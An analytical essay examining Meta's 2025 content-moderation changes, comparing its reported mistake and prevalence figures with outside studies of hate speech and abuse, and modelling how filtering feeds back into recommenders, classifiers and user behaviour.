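### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Besides raising thresholds, Meta had turned off the automated systems that made too many mistakes and given other classifiers more signals. By August the reduction was more than 75% "on a weekly basis", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

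These percentages do not show how much more accurate the filters became, because a platform can also make fewer mistakes by removing less:

mistakes = removals × (1 − precision).

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts with 85% precision, so 150 of the removals are mistakes. If it removes half as many posts at the same precision, it makes 75 mistakes, a 50% reduction. If it removes 375 posts with 90% precision, it makes about 38 mistakes, a 75% reduction. Most of that second reduction comes from removing fewer posts.

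Meta's later figures suggest something similar happened. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so the gain on Facebook could be anywhere from one to eleven percentage points. The comparison is rough because the figures may not cover the same kinds of removal.

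Meta also reports wrongly removing less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. That share is small mainly because people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If the total was 300 billion, for example, 0.1% would be 300 million mistakes. None of these figures separates hate speech from other violations, and none covers demotion.

### More violent content in feeds

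Two kinds of harmful content became more common on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called both increases small, but if we take the midpoint of each range, bullying and harassment rose by about 15% in relative terms and violent and graphic content by about 38%.

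Meta has since given a different explanation for almost every change in violent content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence of violent content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher, no figure in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
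| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The latest figure is about three times the one for late 2024, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to tell how much of this increase is real. In explaining its figures for the second and fourth quarters of 2025, Meta said that prevalence rose when it loosened its filters and fell when it adjusted its detection systems. This is the most direct evidence in Meta's figures that the filters affect exposure, but it concerns violent content, and classifiers may find a bloody image much more easily than a hateful sentence.

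### Hate speech removals fell while prevalence stayed flat

Meta still publishes the prevalence of hate speech, which it calls hateful conduct, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. It says prevalence has remained consistent since the changes. Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026) reports that Good told the Australian commission the figure was roughly 0.02%. The legal magazine LSJ reported that another witness cited 0.01%.

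Facebook acted on about 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. On Instagram the number fell from 7.4 million to 2 million, or 73%. Good accepted that the Facebook figure was about right but told the commission he did not know whether the shift to user reports was the only cause.

The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, argues in *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* that such a large fall in removals with almost no change in prevalence "should not be possible". Either Meta had been removing posts that hardly anyone would have seen, or its prevalence figure misses much of the hate speech people see.

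By the institute's own estimates, the first explanation could be enough. It puts exposure at about 5.8 hateful views a year for each Australian Facebook user and 7.9 for each Instagram user. At the Facebook rate, the platform's more than 3 billion users worldwide would have over 17 billion hateful views a year, or about 4.3 billion a quarter. (The institute's worldwide total for Facebook, 5.8 billion, is too low for that rate.) Facebook acted on 4.6 million fewer items a quarter after the changes. If each of those items got 100 extra views, hateful views would rise by 460 million, or about 11%. Prevalence would go from 0.020% to 0.022%, and both round to 0.02%. If each got 1,000 extra views, prevalence would roughly double, and the rise would be visible in Meta's figures. The flat figure is therefore possible if most of the items were comments or posts with small audiences, but exposure could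 still have risen moderately without changing it.

The second explanation also has some support. Meta first judged four antisemitic posts connected with the commission's work to be within its rules, then removed them on review, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can’t measure antisemitism*. If the reviewers who label views for the prevalence estimate make the same mistakes, the estimate will be too low. But this would explain a flat trend only if the reviewers missed a larger share of hate speech after the changes than before.

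The fall in enforcement also allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. If one or two in ten of the 4.6 million items Facebook no longer acts on each quarter would have been mistakes, as Meta estimates for all removals, then Meta avoids 0.46 to 0.92 million mistakes and leaves up 3.7 to 4.1 million items that broke the old rules. It gives up four to nine correct actions for each mistake it avoids. Under the threshold rule, this makes sense only if a wrongful action is at least four to nine times as bad as a miss.

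The true ratio is probably lower. Meta says it turned off the systems that made the most mistakes, and it no longer considers some of the items violations. Good also told the commission that the old system had restricted Jewish users who were trying to speak out against antisemitism, so some of the mistakes affected the people the rules were meant to protect.

### Relying on users to report hate speech

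Waiting for reports works only if people report hateful posts and reviewers then recognise them. A recommender makes reports less likely because it tends to show hateful posts to people who have engaged with similar ones and so have little reason to complain.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram handles user reports in January and February 2026. It reported 150 accounts and 103 posts through the ordinary reporting system, and Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News (2026). The ADL chose material it considered hateful or extremist, so disagreement about the rules may partly explain the low figure. Even so, 7% is low for a system that depends on reports.

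### Abusive comments to members of Congress

The most detailed outside comparison of the periods before and after the changes is *Safety Off*, a June 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online abuse. Researchers chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. They collected nearly eight million comments on these politicians' posts from the six months before and the six months after the changes.

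Researchers used a classifier built on two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to find comments that probably broke Meta's rules on violence, hate speech or bullying. They applied Meta's current rules to both periods, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. The narrower definition of hate speech therefore cannot explain the change between the two periods.

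Abusive comments more than tripled, from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026). But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). The share of comments that were abusive therefore rose less sharply, from about 1.1% to 1.4%.

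| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Hate speech became about 70% more common per comment, not four times as common, and the rate of bullying did not change. The raw numbers matter more to a politician who receives the threats, but the rates are more useful for judging the filters. Even the rates may partly reflect other changes. Meta was recommending more political posts, which may have brought in strangers who were more hostile than a politician's regular followers, and a new president took office two weeks after the announcement.

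In manual checks, the classifier was about 79% accurate. This probably means that 79% of the comments it flagged were real violations, because a classifier that flags only 1.4% of comments could misjudge 21% of all comments only by missing an enormous amount of abuse. On that reading, about 16,000 of the 78,000 flagged comments were false positives. These errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common in one period than in the other.

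The study also counts comments rather than views, so it does not measure how often people saw abuse. It includes only comments that were still on Facebook when the researchers collected them, so more abuse in the later period could mean that people wrote more of it, that Meta deleted less of it, or both.

Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hate speech did not increase in 2025 and that it could not respond to the report's claims without seeing the full research. WIRED sent Meta a list of the abusive comments. Meta did not discuss the list, and many of the comments disappeared from Facebook hours before publication.

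The CCDH's figures and Meta's measure different things, so Meta's reply does not refute the CCDH's findings. Even if 1,000 people saw each of the 30,000 hateful comments, the comments would have 30 million views in total. At the Australian rate of exposure, Facebook's users would see hateful content more than eight billion times in six months. Abuse of politicians could therefore rise sharply without visibly changing the worldwide average.

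### New Instagram accounts

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism, published a test of Instagram's recommendations. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the researchers opened several new accounts and searched for content about Jewish people. On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. After the researchers watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour, nearly every post on the account's home feed was antisemitic. More than half came from verified accounts.

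Harrison Dupré, a reporter for the technology site Futurism, then described a similar test in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026). Dupré searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism" on a new account. The first results mixed posts about Jewish culture with conspiracy theories. Dupré opened some of the hateful posts and scrolled through a handful of accounts that shared them, but did not like or follow anything. Antisemitic posts appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Instagram later added videos about racial pseudoscience and conspiracy theories about Muslims.

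Meta called the Nexus Project's report inaccurate in places and again cited its own prevalence figures. It told Harrison Dupré that creating an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". It also said it was improving its detection of coded antisemitic language.

Meta is right that such accounts do not show what people typically see, but the tests do show that a brief interest in hateful posts can be enough to fill a new feed with them. They cannot tell us whether searching for neutral terms alone has this effect, because in both tests someone also opened or watched hateful posts. A second account that made the same searches but opened only posts about Jewish culture would have been a useful comparison.

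Such feeds could also exist despite Meta's low average. If 100,000 people in every billion saw only hateful posts, nobody else saw any, and everyone viewed the same number of posts, prevalence would be only 0.01%.

The tests also don't show that Meta's changes caused the problem, because nobody ran the same searches in 2024. Some of the posts may be within the rules. Meta prohibits Holocaust denial and claims that Jewish people control the media or politics, but a flattering video about German soldiers is harder to classify. The articles don't include a count of the posts that broke a rule. Other posts used code, such as "tiny hats" or a juice box emoji for Jewish people, which a classifier could have missed even at the old thresholds.

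### Separating the filters from the rules

Hate speech could have increased on Meta's platforms even though its measured prevalence stayed flat, because Meta's rules became narrower. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In the example, reviewers judge each view from two periods under both the old and the new rules.

| When people viewed the posts | Hateful under the 2024 rules | Hateful under the 2025 rules |
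|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.020% | 0.012% |
| Late 2025 | 0.035% | 0.020% |

A platform that measured each period by the rules in force at the time would report 0.020% in both, even though hate speech increased by 75% under the old rules and 67% under the new ones. Meta could publish such a table by having reviewers relabel stored samples from both periods. Using the same reviewers and instructions would also remove the effect of its changes in training.

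Relabelling would still not show how much of an increase came from the filters, because Meta changed them for all affected users at about the same time and kept no public control group. Political events, the return of political recommendations and the filters could all have contributed. To isolate the filters' effect, Meta could apply the 2024 thresholds to a random 1% of users and hide from them any post the old systems would have removed. Reviewers could then use one version of the rules to compare how much hate speech this group and other users saw.

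An easier method would be for Meta to run the old classifiers in the background without acting on their scores, record how many views each post received after the old system would have removed it, and have reviewers label a sample. This would show how many harmless posts stayed up because of the change and how many views of hateful posts it added. None of the published figures show this. The method would miss changes in what people write, such as any later violations that deleting a post and warning its author would have prevented.

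The results would also need a breakdown by country, language and target group. Good told the commission that Meta does not track hate speech by target group, so even a reliable overall figure could stay flat while abuse of one group doubled.

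## How filtering feeds back into the system

Filtering changes the data that the recommender and the classifier later learn from. It can also change what users look for and what authors write. The table lists these four feedback effects.

| Feedback effect | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender learns from logs that lack hidden posts | It never finds out how a user would have reacted to them | Field experiments on related changes to feeds, but not on a platform's own hate speech filter |
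| The classifier learns from its own flags | Hateful posts that it missed enter the training data as harmless | Modelled only |
| Users look elsewhere | Someone who misses hostile posts opens another app | Measured in the field for toxicity |
| Authors adapt | An author respells a slur or drops a topic | Measured in part, for threats on Facebook and for chat messages |

Almost none of the field evidence isolates hate speech. Most of it concerns toxicity or rule-breaking in general, and one experiment concerns neither.

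### Logs that lack hidden posts

Users cannot react to a post they never see, so a filter leaves gaps in the records the recommender uses to predict engagement. The effect of these gaps depends on how the platform logs hidden posts.

Suppose the recommender selects 25 posts about immigration for one user, and a filter that acts after ranking removes 20 of them as hateful. The user sees the other five and replies to one, an engagement rate of 20%. If the log wrongly counts all 25 posts as shown, the rate appears to be 4%. The system will then rank harmless posts about immigration lower for this user, including news reports and rebuttals of hateful claims. A correct log avoids this error but still has no data on how the user would have reacted to the 20 hidden posts. The recommender therefore keeps its old estimate of the user's interest in such posts, which will again affect what the user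 sees if the platform loosens the filter.

Researchers described loops of this kind before they could test them on real platforms. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed early simulations in which a recommender learns from behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. In theory, such a system can push users towards almost any kind of content. Some studies of real platforms found significant harm, some found small effects and some found none. Knott and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the methods available to outside researchers, who could not randomly assign users to different versions of a recommender. They proposed that governments work with companies to run such experiments.

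A field experiment from 2022 shows how far a small change to ranking can spread, although it had nothing to do with hate speech or toxicity. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus *b* to the ranking score of these videos for users in the treatment group:

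score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b*.

The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the videos, so the campaign boosted at most one recommendation per person, on a platform where people receive about 400 a day. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

The campaign backfired. In a comparison of 100,000 users from each group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommended videos that were about games rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, and the share about books fell by 2.4%.

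Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it recorded too few reactions to change its recommendations. The reminders produced new reactions, and the system adjusted. A filter could have the opposite effect by preventing the reactions that would correct a mistaken estimate.

The researchers think an adjustment by the recommender explains the lasting changes across many categories better than the idea that the videos simply worked as advertisements for celebrities. But recommendations follow what people watch, so a change in users' tastes could also have altered recommendations for weeks. Oddly, celebrity entertainment gained much less than games. The experiment is better evidence that the effects spread than of what caused them. The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because the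 estimates imply that receiving one video of under 30 seconds nearly doubled a person's late-night use.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of filtering itself, using automated accounts on YouTube. Moving harmful videos down the list reduced later recommendations of them, but the reduction was not significant for hate and harassment alone.

### Retraining on the classifier's own flags

Suppose people start using a new nickname for an ethnic group as an insult and publish 200 hateful posts containing it. The classifier flags 120 of them, and reviewers confirm that all 120 are hateful. Nobody reviews the other 80, so the platform adds them to its training data as harmless. As a result, 40% of these hateful posts have the wrong label.

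Consider the case where a classifier catches 120 of 200 hateful posts and is retrained on data that labels those 120 hateful and the 80 it missed not hateful. The damage depends on whether the classifier can tell the two groups apart. If it cannot, training pushes its score for all such posts towards the share labelled hateful, which is 120/200 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the retrained classifier would miss all 200. If the 80 missed posts share a feature, such as a different spelling, the classifier can learn to score them near 0 and the others near 1, and it will then keep missing that 40%.

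The classifier's true recall on hateful posts of this kind is 60%, but it appears to be 100% when measured against the platform's own labels. Those labels include only 120 such posts, and the classifier flagged all of them.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged posts reveals the error. If there are 100,000 unflagged posts, including the 80, a random sample of 5,000 should contain about

5,000 × 80 / 100,000 = 4

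hateful posts of the new kind. Each one stands for 20 posts in the full set, so the estimate is 80 missed posts. With only four finds, the 95% range is wide, from about 20 to 200. A sample of 25,000 should contain about 20 and would narrow the range to roughly 50 to 120. Even the smaller sample shows that the platform should not treat unflagged posts as harmless, and it supplies correctly labelled examples for the next round of training.

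A platform can find more of the missed posts with the same effort by sampling risky posts more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day for several policies. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, but every post viewed that day has some chance. The prevalence estimate then gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be chosen, so oversampling risky posts does not inflate it.

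In the example, suppose 10,000 of the unflagged posts have middling scores and contain 60 of the 80 hateful ones. Reviewers check 2,500 of those 10,000 posts and 2,500 of the other 90,000. On average they find 15 hateful posts in the first group, each representing 4 hateful posts, and 0.56 in the second, each representing 36. The estimate is still 15 × 4 + 0.56 × 36 = 80, but reviewers now find about 16 missed posts instead of 4. The method helps least with hateful posts that the classifier scores very low, which might include the courteous post about Muslim families.

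Mistakes by reviewers matter more in such a sample than they would among flagged posts. Pinterest uses a language model as its reviewer and checks it against human decisions. If a reviewer recognises a share *r* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless posts, then

measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

The true rate of hateful posts among the unflagged posts is 0.08%. If the reviewer correctly identifies 90% of hateful posts (*r* = 0.9) and wrongly calls 0.1% of the other posts hateful (*f* = 0.1%), the measured rate is 0.17%, more than twice the true one. So someone has to recheck the posts that the reviewer calls hateful, or the platform has to estimate *r* and *f* and correct for them.

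User reports are a poor substitute for sampling. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violations on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

Random review takes a lot of work where hate speech is rare. In *NaijaHate*, reviewing the 1% of Nigerian tweets with the highest scores caught 60% of the hateful ones, and reviewing the top 10% caught 76%. The remaining 24% were among the other 90% of tweets. Since 0.16% of all tweets were hateful, about one in 2,300 of these lower-scoring tweets was hateful, and someone who reviewed 1,000 of them a day at random would find one every two or three days.

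In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model how a platform should use its limited reviewers when only reviewed posts receive labels. They cite Facebook's figures of about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Platforms commonly send reviewers the posts whose predicted harm is close to the borderline. This helps with current decisions, but each label also improves later decisions about similar posts. They prove that ignoring this second benefit can be inefficient, and propose prioritizing, one at a time, the review of posts from a type that the system has little information about.

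That rule works when the system can detect its own uncertainty. If the classifier confuses the 80 missed posts with a familiar, harmless kind, it won't send them for review, and only a random sample is likely to find them.

Evidence from real platforms is missing. *Venire* (2024), which presents a tool for sending difficult cases to moderator panels, warns that selection effects in moderation records could make a model trained on them less accurate, but leaves measuring the problem to future work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) extends the theory to a system that decides which questions a language model should pass to human experts. The language model stays fixed, and the system improves its decisions using only the experts' answers. A platform could measure the effect of selection by training one classifier with labels from random samples and another without them, then testing both on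 the same reviewed posts.

### Kalra's experiment in India

Users can respond to a filter by looking elsewhere for what it hides. In the 2022 extension experiment, users spent less time on the filtered platforms and moved most of the time they saved to sites without a filter. A much larger experiment in India removed personalization, which matches posts to users' tastes, but did not filter anything. Toxic posts could therefore still appear in every feed.

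*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment run with "TipTop", a pseudonym for a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users. From February 2023, two million randomly chosen users received random posts in place of personalized ones, while a control group of six million others kept the usual feed. The platform's terms of service covered such tests, and users did not know they were taking part.

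The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version over the first month. A post counted as toxic if its text scored above 0.2 on Perspective, a low threshold that Kalra chose after comparing scores with human judgements. The main results therefore concern toxicity. A separate analysis covers toxic political posts, most of which attacked Muslims.

On average, users with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform, or about two and a half hours less over the month. The table compares the fifth of users whose earlier feeds had the highest share of toxic posts with the fifth whose feeds had the lowest.

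| Outcome over one month | All users | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed, control group | 19 | 38 | 10 |
| Change in toxic posts viewed | −27% | −49% | About 3 more posts |
| Change in all posts viewed | −14% | −23% | No fall |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | −34% | No rise |

Random selection gave everyone roughly the average mix of posts, so people who had been getting many toxic posts got fewer, and people who had been getting few got more. A filter would have reduced toxic posts for both groups and left the rest of their feeds personalized. The 35% fall in time spent is therefore not an estimate of how much filtering would reduce time spent, because users also lost the greetings, religious posts and other harmless material the recommender had chosen for them.

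Users also became 18% more likely to share a toxic post they saw. They shared fewer toxic posts in total, but shares fell less than views. The averages for all users imply a rise of only about 10% (0.80/0.73), so the 18% presumably comes from averaging each user's own ratio.

Kalra concludes that people seek out posts that match their tastes, but the evidence for this within the platform is limited. Users with random feeds searched more often, but posts found by searching made up only 0.004% of shares, too few to explain the result. People who like to share toxic posts may instead have shared a larger proportion of the few they still received.

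There is better evidence that users went to other platforms. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, those in the treatment group who had previously seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms, while the least exposed users did not. These are self-reports, and more time on another platform doesn't necessarily mean more exposure to toxic posts. The survey found no difference in political attitudes between people with random and personalized feeds.

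Kalra's (2026) research summary in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* attributes the fall in exposure mainly to reduced use by people more interested in toxic posts. The 2025 figures only partly support this. If the share of toxic posts in feeds had stayed the same, a 14% fall in all posts viewed would have cut toxic views by 14%, about half of the actual reduction; the rest came from a fall in that share.

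Kalra also used a model to estimate how strongly feeds influence sharing. If *q* is the toxic share of a user's feed and *p* is the user's own taste for toxic posts, the toxic share of what the user passes on is

*s* = *q*^θ × *p*^(1 − θ).

The estimate of θ is 0.16, so halving *q* would reduce *s* by only about 10% (0.5^0.16 ≈ 0.9). On this estimate, changing the feed does little in the short term to change what people want to share. The experiment changed the feeds of only 1% of users, so it could not show how authors would respond if everyone had random feeds.

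### Harm from a perfectly filtered feed

In Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a recommender can contribute to harm even if it never recommends a harmful item. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observations of users. The model makes three main assumptions:

- The filter is perfect, so harmful items exist only outside the platform.
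- At each step, the user either accepts a recommendation or chooses something from everything available, including the harmful items.
- The user's tastes move towards whatever the user has just chosen.

A list of numbers *u* describes the user's tastes, and another list *v* describes each item. The item's appeal is *e*^(*v*·*u*), which is larger when the two match. If *S* is the total appeal of the recommended items and *c* is a constant, the probability that the user accepts one is

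*P*(click) = *S* / (*S* + *c*).

Let *h* be the harmful items' share of the total appeal of everything available. The probability of a harmful choice is then

*P*(harm) = (1 − *P*(click)) × *h*.

The platform wants clicks and wants to avoid harm, so it maximises *P*(click) − λ*P*(harm), where λ is the importance it gives to harm. If tastes never change, *h* is fixed and the expression becomes

(1 + λ*h*) × *P*(click) − λ*h*.

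This rises with *P*(click) for any value of λ. The platform should therefore recommend the most appealing items, as it would to maximize clicks alone, because users who accept a recommendation are not looking for harmful material elsewhere.

The conclusion changes once recommendations affect tastes. After each choice, the user's new tastes are, on average,

*u*_new = β*u*₀ + α*v* + (1 − α − β)*u*,

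where *u*₀ is the user's underlying taste, *v* is the chosen item, and α and β set how strongly each one pulls. A harmless item that resembles harmful ones can now increase *h*.

Suppose a provocative but permitted video has a 60% chance of a click, a calm one has a 50% chance, and a user who doesn't click has a 5% chance (*h*) of making a harmful choice. The chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% for the provocative video and 2.5% for the calm one, so the provocative video gets more clicks and leads to less harm. But if months of provocative videos raise the chance of a click to 70% and *h* to 20%, the chance of harm rises to 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. If months of calm videos would instead have brought the chance of a click to 55% and *h* to 4%, the chance of harm would be 1.8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how recommending the video with the lower immediate risk can lead to more harm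 later. This gives platforms a reason to demote borderline content besides the incentives it creates for authors.

Updating the user's profile regularly does not solve the problem. Chee and colleagues prove that a system can do arbitrarily badly if it repeatedly estimates the user's current tastes and then picks the best recommendations for them. Each step treats tastes as fixed, so λ has no influence on the choice. When the system chooses recommendations, it has to account for how they will change the user's tastes.

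The researchers tested such a method in simulations based on real film ratings, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's guide for parents gave it the worst rating in any category, such as violence or profanity, so the test did not measure hate speech or toxicity. For action films, the probability of a harmful choice was 5.5% with the new method and 7.1% with one that assumed fixed tastes. The probability of a click was slightly higher with the new method, at 81% compared with 78%.

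How much this matters in practice depends on how quickly tastes change. The simulations set α at 0.5 for harmless films, so half of a user's new profile came from the last film chosen. Kalra's estimate suggests a much weaker influence, although it concerns sharing over a single month, and tastes may change more over years. The model also assumes that users who reject a recommendation choose from everything available based on appeal alone, but many would scroll on or stop browsing.

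### How authors adapt

Users can respond to a filter by disguising what they write. This is called algospeak, which *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes as slang that online communities developed to avoid censorship. The survey also cites 2016 research on communities that promote eating disorders, where some users turned to complex variants of words.

According to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a hateful post with too little disguise is easy to detect, while one with too much is hard for its intended readers to understand. In an example with invented numbers, a lightly disguised post gets past the filter 30% of the time and is clear to 95% of readers, so it both gets through and is understood in about 0.3 × 0.95 = 29% of cases. A moderate disguise with rates of 70% and 80% succeeds in 56% of cases, and a heavy one with rates of 95% and 20% succeeds in 19%.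 If retraining the filter cuts the moderate disguise's chance of getting through to 20%, its success rate falls to 16%. Posters then have to invent a new code and wait for readers to learn it. Quick retraining can therefore reduce the reach of coded hate even if the filter never catches every version.

Most direct observations of users adapting to filters come from outside recommended feeds. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) followed 94 users of the gaming platform whose chat messages the filter had blocked, and found that they reworded or respelled later messages to get around it.

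Users who learn to disguise threats complicate the finding by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues that deleting a threatening comment on Facebook led the commenter to break the rules less often. The study counted only violations that Facebook hid or deleted, so it could not distinguish these users from those who stopped making threats. Human reviewers could tell them apart by reading a random sample of their later comments.

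Users may also avoid harmless words or topics because they fear their posts will be filtered. Groups have more reason to do this if classifiers wrongly flag their posts more often. This self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody can count the posts people decide not to write.

The Facebook study provides some indirect evidence. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment led to about 13 fewer later comments (95% range 5 to 21), compared with about 28 later comments in threads where the comment scored just below the threshold. Deletion prevented only about one later violation, so most of the missing comments would probably have followed the rules. The others in the thread may have had less to argue about rather than been afraid to write, since Facebook did not tell them about the deletion.

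Authors can also make the retraining problem worse by adapting to the classifier. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 120 of 200 hateful posts and missed 80 that used a different spelling. Suppose half of the authors it caught switch to that spelling the next month. If they write as many posts as before, the classifier flags 60 and misses 140. The platform would record half as many hateful posts of this kind, although users published just as many. A random sample of 5,000 out of 100,000 unflagged posts would now contain about seven of them, up from four. Because these numbers are so small, the platform would need a larger sample, or several months of samples, to be confident that the increase was real.
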